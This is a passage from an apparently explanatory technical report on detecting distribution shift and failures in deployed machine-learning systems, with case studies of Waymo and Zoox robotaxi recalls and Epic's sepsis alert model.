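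### Three ways to score an input

The simplest detectors flag an input when the network's confidence is low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed using confidence to find both errors and unfamiliar inputs, and the method is still a standard comparison. But when Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers, detectors based on confidence and similar scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

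Other detectors measure how far an input's internal representation lies from those of the training data, as RoboART does with edited images. This works only if the network represents the relevant difference. In one test, a network was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, so it was not trained to distinguish cats from dogs. It represented dogs so similarly to the familiar images that the detector's AUROC was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

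A third approach flags inputs on which several trained copies of a network disagree, which is the sign of underspecification described earlier. Li and colleagues object that the copies become more confident as the amount of familiar data increases, even on inputs that are still unfamiliar. Developers can also train a network to give low-confidence outputs on examples of unusual inputs. This training helped detect most new kinds of object, but it lowered accuracy on altered images of familiar objects by over 10%. For the arm, it could improve the alarms but make sorting worse in dim light.

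### Setting a false-alarm rate

All these scores need a threshold, and conformal calibration is a common way to set one. The developer records the highest score in each of several successful runs. With 19 such runs, a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest. Setting the threshold at the highest of the 19 scores therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per run. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets its thresholds this way.

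The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the developer might have recorded. For any one set, there is about a 14% chance (0.9^19) that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10%. The method also does not guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch.

The ranking argument no longer holds after a shift. A new lamp may raise every score, so that nearly every successful run crosses the threshold, or lower them, so that the monitor misses failures it used to catch. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proves the limit on false alarms only for runs from the same distribution as the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) adds that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operators' behaviour weaken the guarantee in practice.

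One remedy is to include altered conditions in the calibration. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with extra objects, clutter or reworded instructions, both to train a failure detector and to set its threshold. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught, was averaged over nine thresholds. It rose from 0.41 to 0.54 on one real robot policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 on another. A rule that always predicts failure would score 0.73 on the first policy and 0.77 on the second, so the improved detector still did worse than a permanent alarm on the first.

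### Rare failures make most alarms false

Suppose the arm receives 1,000 inputs, 10 of which will lead to a harmful mistake. A detector catches 95% of the harmful inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average it raises 9.5 real alarms and 49.5 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are real. An operator who checks every alarm makes about six checks for each failure caught.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common failures are. For the same detector, it would be 68% if 100 in 1,000 inputs were harmful, and about 2% if one in 1,000 were. Failures are usually far more common in tests than in normal service. About 60% of the real-robot runs in the tests by Rajaprakash and colleagues failed, judging by the F1 score of the rule that always predicts failure. At that rate, 97% of this detector's alarms would be real.

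A second detector with the same error rates could help by checking only the flagged inputs. About 78% of the remaining alarms would then be real if the two detectors' mistakes were independent, but they often aren't. When Li and colleagues added a confidence score to a distance score, the combination did not consistently beat either score alone.

### Features that a narrow network discards

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that a narrow network, trained on a single domain, tends to lose the features that would reveal an input from another. For example, a network that classifies colon tissue sees only tissue in training, so recognising that an image shows tissue does not help it choose between classes.

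Their theorem treats training as minimising

I(x; z) − β × I(z; y),

where x is the image, z the network's representation of it, y the class and β a weight. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The theorem assumes that the features identifying the domain are independent of those identifying the class. Storing the domain features then raises the first term without improving the second, so the best representation contains no information about them.

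Real networks don't compress their inputs this completely. To test how much they lose in practice, the researchers used 11 single-domain datasets, including tissue samples, satellite images and yoga poses. They trained networks on about two-thirds of the classes in each and tested detectors on the remaining classes and on foreign images, such as handwritten digits and street numbers. Thresholds again accepted 95% of familiar images. On colon tissue, the confidence detector missed an average of 53% of the images across eight foreign datasets. It missed 38% of the handwritten digits, one of the eight datasets. On satellite images, it missed 41% of the new types of land use, such as rivers, and 50% of the foreign images, although the foreign images look far less like the training images.

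The proposed fix runs a filter before the ordinary detector. The filter uses DINOv2, a general-purpose image network trained on a wide variety of pictures, with its weights unchanged. It rejects any image that lies too far from the narrow network's training images in DINOv2's representation, with the threshold set so that 99% of those images pass. The ordinary detector then checks the remaining images using the narrow network's own representation. The table gives averages over ten of the datasets for one type of network.

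| Detector | New classes missed | Foreign images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 62% | 39% |
| Distance in the narrow network | 64% | 26% |
| Distance in DINOv2 | 80% | 1% |
| DINOv2 filter, then distance in the narrow network | 64% | 2.5% |

The filter nearly solves the problem of foreign images but doesn't help with new classes. At the arm's bench, it would probably catch a covered lens but not a new kind of defect. It also missed 52.5% of foreign images on the eleventh dataset, photographs of rocks, because unusual training images, such as a marble countertop, had pushed the threshold too far out. Letting 2% of the training images fall outside the threshold instead of 1% cut the misses to 28% but caused more false alarms.

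These results support a partial version of the theory. A different distance measure, applied to the same colon-tissue network, missed only 12.5% of foreign images, so the network had kept some information about the domain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't measure the lost information directly.

### Predicting robot failures and missed people

A monitor can also learn from past failures instead of looking for unusual inputs. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested this on OpenVLA, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut its successes from 57 to 17 out of 100 simulated runs. They trained a simple classifier on the activity of one layer to recognise the last steps before a failure.

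Within the failed runs with the rectangle, the classifier's AUROC was 0.97, while disagreement among the robot's proposed movements scored 0.50, no better than guessing. But the classifier was fitted and tested on the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the result doesn't show that it can predict failures in new runs. When the image was shifted sideways instead, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.69 without refitting. The classifier could not be tested on a colour change because none of the 100 runs with that change failed, which is odd because 43 of the 100 runs with unaltered images failed.

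Despite its high AUROC, the monitor also gave 3.3 warnings per unaltered run when the threshold was set at the 95th percentile of scores from those runs. Some warnings may have been justified, since many unaltered runs fail, but they would still interrupt an operator several times in a typical run.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor that predicts when an object detector will miss a person. It compares the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose image network and rejects the image if they don't match. They trained it on photographs labelled by whether the detector had missed anyone. On ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people overall and 84.5% of those in the images the monitor accepted. Three standard anomaly detectors raised the figure only to about 65%, because most misses occurred in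 images that were not unusual.

The gain was much smaller after a shift. Across six new kinds of image, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the share of people found rose from 29.1% to 34.2% on average. In bad weather, the most relevant case for a car, it rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for new domains as well, which contradicts its results. The published results also omit the share of images rejected, which matters because a monitor that rejected every crowded street could score well but be of little use to a driver.

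### Separating harmful change from harmless change

Detecting a fall in average performance requires a batch of inputs. The accuracy estimates described earlier can check for a fall once, but a monitor has to keep checking without raising an alarm at every harmless change. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) developed CALD, a method for networks that make predictions from tables of data.

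1. Take a batch of new records without answers and a set of familiar records with known answers.
2. Briefly retrain the last part of the network to stay right on the familiar records while contradicting its own earlier predictions on the new ones.
3. Measure the remaining error on the familiar records.
4. Raise an alarm if this error is lower than in about 95% of trials in which the "new" batch was also familiar.

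If the new records resemble the familiar ones, the two aims conflict, and the error stays high. If they differ, the network can satisfy both, and the error falls.

The researchers tested CALD with two networks on 14 shifts, counting a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. With the better network for each dataset, CALD detected six of the seven harmful shifts at least 99% of the time and the seventh 71% of the time. It raised no alarm at least 92% of the time on four of the seven harmless shifts, but raised one almost every time on two others. CALD is still a clear improvement on a standard distance detector, which raised an alarm on every batch in five of the seven harmless shifts.

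But a user would have to choose one network in advance, and one of the two detected a shift between hospitals only 19% of the time. The researchers also used data from known shifts to choose a training setting, so the guaranteed limit on false alarms doesn't apply to the main results. They report similar average detection with a fixed setting.

They also prove that no monitor of this kind can track harm perfectly. Accuracy falls only if more inputs land where the network makes mistakes, but the monitor also responds to shifts among inputs the network handles correctly. If the factory began sorting twice as many of one easy part, the images would change and accuracy might rise. CALD doesn't cover label shift or concept shift.

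When old records have known answers, engineers can instead reproduce the observed change on them and measure its effect. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because a broken link between two databases fills their records with zeros, which is unrelated to whether they plan to leave.

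Their method imitates both causes, the data fault and the change in subscribers. It introduces the same fault into old records at the rate now seen in service, and gives more weight to old records that resemble current subscribers in the columns unaffected by the fault. Engineers then run the model on the altered records and measure its accuracy against the known answers. When values were missing, estimates that assumed unchanged accuracy were off by 13.5 percentage points on average. Imitating only the fault reduced the error to 12.3 points, imitating only the change in subscribers reduced it to 4.5, and imitating both reduced it to 3.0.

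A 12-week example shows why the size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. In week 6, the link failed for a substantial share of subscribers, but repairing it would have improved predictions very little. In week 8, the method missed a sharp drop in performance. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled, for reasons the reweighting did not capture. Leest and colleagues simulated the faults and mostly assumed that engineers had identified them correctly, so results in a working company could be worse.

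### Responding to an alarm

An alarm is useful only if someone or something can still prevent the harm. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore evaluates the alarm and the response together, accounting for how often failures occur and the drawbacks of each response. Its experiments ran only in simulation, and in all 262 failures the robot ran out of time, so they provide no evidence about drops or collisions.

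The obvious response is to stop. According to *Physical AI* (2026), the machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three ways to do this: cutting the power at once, stopping under control and then cutting the power, and stopping with the power still on. Cutting the power at once could make an arm drop a heavy part it is holding. A legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall, and *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) treats the safety of an emergency stop as dependent on the robot's state at that moment. A driverless taxi that stops in its lane can block traffic. A car should normally reach a safe place such as the roadside, but *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that this manoeuvre can itself cause a collision.

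*ARC-2* (2026) gives the example of a robot moving a patient from bed to wheelchair, and argues that the decision to stop needs the same risk assessment as the decision to continue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping halfway injures the patient 5% of the time and continuing through a real fault injures the patient 20% of the time. If 16% of alarms are real, continuing after an alarm causes injury in about 3% of cases, so stopping is more dangerous. If half the alarms are real, continuing causes injury in 10% of cases, and the robot should stop. It may be better still to return the patient to a supported position before stopping.

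The system can also hand control to a person. *ARC-2* requires the handover request to state the system's condition, what triggered the alarm and what the operator needs to take over. This works only if a qualified person is available and has time to understand the situation, which is unlikely if a part is already slipping from the gripper.

Switching to a simpler controller avoids that delay. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes that adaptive traffic signals fall back to fixed timings with a pedestrian phase in every cycle. The fallback must not depend on the component that failed. If a dirty lens caused the alarm, a simpler policy that uses the same camera may do no better, but the arm could lower the part it is holding to a known position using only its joint sensors.

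*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends confirming that someone has resolved the cause before the system resumes normal work. It also recommends limiting the number of automatic recovery attempts, since each one can add wear, delay or unwanted contact.

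## Checking predictions against systems in service: driverless taxis and a hospital alarm

Driverless taxis leave an unusually good public record of how such monitors and responses work in service. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its cars must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and say how it will fix it. The fix is often a software update, though it is still called a recall. Most of the recent reports are about Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that runs the country's largest driverless taxi service.

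| Event | Did the cars detect the condition? | What went wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | Yes | Too many cars asked remote staff for help at once | New software |
| San Antonio flood, April 2026 | Yes | The car slowed but drove on into the water | Narrower operating domain, later new software |
| Phoenix ramp closures, April 2026 | No | Cars drove past the signs into roadworks | Temporary freeway limits, better information on closures |
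| Bay Area lane closures, May 2026 | Not always | Cars drove between cones, some to avoid other hazards | New software |
| Smoke from a fire in a traffic lane, June 2026 (Zoox) | Possibly too late | The car entered heavy smoke, then braked hard | New software |
| Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Unclear | Cars again drove into closed lanes | No freeway driving until new software is ready |

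All these cars were carrying out driverless operations that their companies had approved, so approval was no protection against failure.

### A power cut and a queue

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and some cars waited too long for an answer.

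GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* ("The traffic lights went out, and the robotaxis froze"), a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times and that workers had to clear about 60 of the cars from the roads by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

A test of one car at one dark signal could have missed this failure, because it arose from the number of cars requesting help at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 remote workers each need a minute to answer a request. At 90 requests a minute, they can keep up. At 110, the backlog grows by ten cars a minute and reaches 600 after an hour. A simulator with only one car would not show this threshold, but a forecaster could calculate it from the number of workers and the rate at which they answer requests.

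Waymo responded with a software update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts, as Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026, which may reduce the number of requests. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff who help each car separately may struggle to clear a jam.

### Water on the road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross but continued at reduced speed. The flood swept it into a creek. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo in the city earlier that month.

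Waymo had foreseen floods well enough to build a car that could detect one. The car detected this flood but then responded wrongly, so it would have passed a test that measured only detection.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo applied an interim fix on the day of the accident that narrowed the operating domain. The company used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

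A narrower domain helps only if the company can tell when conditions fall outside it. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that a sudden storm on 20 May trapped an empty Waymo before the weather service had issued any flood alert and before the company's own triggers took effect. In the same storm, a passenger's car got stuck three times, once after entering a flooded road at normal speed, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). Cars with the fault described in the recall slowed down, so this car's speed suggests that it may not have detected the water. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how its cars would respond to a burst water main, which no weather alert would predict.

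The company then paused service in six southern cities. When it returned to San Antonio in September, it had updated the software to detect floodwater better, adjust the route, and respond faster to changing weather, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

Waymo's cars had trouble with flooding again on 18 November 2026, this time in San Francisco, where one blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down elsewhere. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, but did not pause the service until about 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). The company had predicted the hazard but kept some cars on the road for too long.

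### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's staff had also anticipated the next source of trouble. When the company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, one of its software engineering directors noted that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. The director correctly identified two factors but gave no estimate of how often the cars would mishandle them.

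The first recorded failures were in Phoenix. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into planned roadworks, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. Better maps of planned closures might prevent the first error, but fixing the second requires changing how the cars weigh hazards.

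Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

The failures returned in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) summarises a later filing that lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway driving in its other markets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department said the November incidents happened despite the corrections made after May.

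On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall over closed lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on the software the next day. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026), published on 1 December, mentions Waymo's withdrawal from highways but does not mention a return.

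The June update did not solve the problem. There were 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These counts are not enough to estimate how much the update helped. The first 13 incidents occurred on only three days, so they are much weaker evidence than 13 independent failures would be, and the cars may have met more closures in the autumn. An estimate would require knowing how many closed lanes the cars had handled correctly.

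### Smoke, police and school buses

Zoox, the robotaxi company owned by Amazon, had a similar problem with a fire. On 20 June 2026, one of its cars entered heavy smoke in a lane that nobody had yet closed with cones, then braked hard while trying to steer away. A remote worker guided it back out. Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* reports that Zoox recalled 105 vehicles for an update that "enhances existing capability" to detect and respond to smoke. Zoox had therefore anticipated smoke, but the description doesn't show whether the car detected it late or responded late. Zoox said it knew of no other such case. Earlier in July, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, had written to driverless-car companies that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases".

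Police officers create a different difficulty because they can temporarily override the usual rules. On 6 November, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in this manoeuvre, called a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes.

A separate recall followed a crash on 8 May at an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies, the car stopped as instructed, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and it moved forward and hit another vehicle. The car had detected the signal correctly but did not keep following it once the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished rolling out a software update for this fault in early November.

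A software update can also create a shift. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced a fault in how its cars behaved around school buses to software versions beginning with its release of 20 August 2025. In one case that September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus but drove on before the bus had retracted its stop sign. The cars' behaviour can get worse even if the roads stay the same, so miles driven with an old version are imperfect evidence about a new one. NHTSA is investigating whether the repair worked, since most of the reported violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the repair.

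Koopman argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo has repeatedly relied on quick fixes that failed. The school-bus, flood and freeway records support the narrower point that similar failures continued after a fix. They don't show that the fixes had no effect, because the fleet was growing and recall reports leave out successful encounters.

### Fewer injuries, repeated failures

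Waymo's crash record looks much better than this list of incidents suggests. The company claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In June, TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reported that the company's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a driver.

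These comparisons are Waymo's own, but there is some outside evidence about the trend. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that a newspaper's analysis of federal data found Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it added cars. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes recorded in California by 19 November. That figure doesn't account for how many more miles Waymo's cars drove than others did.

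A system can perform well on average but very poorly in rare conditions. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles, and a driverless fleet has 0.18, which is 82% fewer. If the fleet's rate is 0.10 in ordinary conditions, and it drives one mile in 10,000 in unusual conditions, its rate there could be 800 per million miles. These numbers are invented, and the real rate in unusual conditions is probably far lower, but the average alone can't rule out a rate that high.

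Many of the failures also don't count as injury crashes. The San Antonio car was empty, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. A car that blocks an ambulance may cause serious harm without crashing. At GSMinfo's figure of about 500,000 paid rides a week, the 11 autumn incidents amount to roughly one in 260,000 rides.

Another difference from human driving is that the whole fleet runs similar software. One human driver's bad decision at a row of cones is weak evidence that the next driver will make one too, but seven Waymo cars made the same kind of mistake on one day. Crashes per mile don't show whether failures are spread over a year or happen together, and failures that happen together can overwhelm remote staff and emergency services.

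If taxis stay parked during storms while people keep driving, the two crash rates are also harder to compare, because the taxis avoid some of the most dangerous miles. Parking them is a sensible safety measure, but their crash rate then doesn't show how they would perform in a storm. For a fair comparison, the human benchmark would have to exclude the same conditions.

The crash record is strong evidence about conditions like those in which the cars have driven most of their miles, but weaker evidence about a new city or type of road, where the mix of conditions changes. A count of zero has the same limitation. Tesla claims that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries, but a forecaster can't use that claim to put a useful limit on the risk without knowing how many miles the cars drove and where.

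### What Waymo had said about simulation

In February 2026, two months before the San Antonio flood, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Waymo said the simulator could generate events too rare to record at scale, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant.

The announcement shows that Waymo was working on rare events, but not that it had tested the decisions that later failed. To test how a car responds to a flooded road, engineers have to generate the scene, vary the depth of the water and the speed limit, and count slowing down without stopping as a failure. Testing for the power cut would have required simulating many cars and the staff who assist them. Closed lanes and school buses are common enough to test on real roads, so a shortage of rare scenes does not explain those failures.

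### A hospital alarm

Epic, a major supplier of hospital record systems, built a model to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and warn staff about patients at risk. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the model performed worse than that even on average.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Part of the gap between this AUROC and the developer's may come from differences in how the researchers and the developer defined sepsis. But a hospital that relied on the developer's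 figures would have expected a much more useful alarm.

A sepsis model's measured accuracy also depends on when its predictions are made. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found an AUROC of 0.87 when they included predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they used only those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Later records contain signs that doctors already suspect an infection, such as orders for tests and antibiotics. A model can score well by picking up those signs without giving doctors an early warning.

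Epic revised the model in 2022. It adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training may reduce the shift between hospitals, but each hospital then runs a different fitted model, so a good result at one hospital does not establish how well the alarm will work at another.
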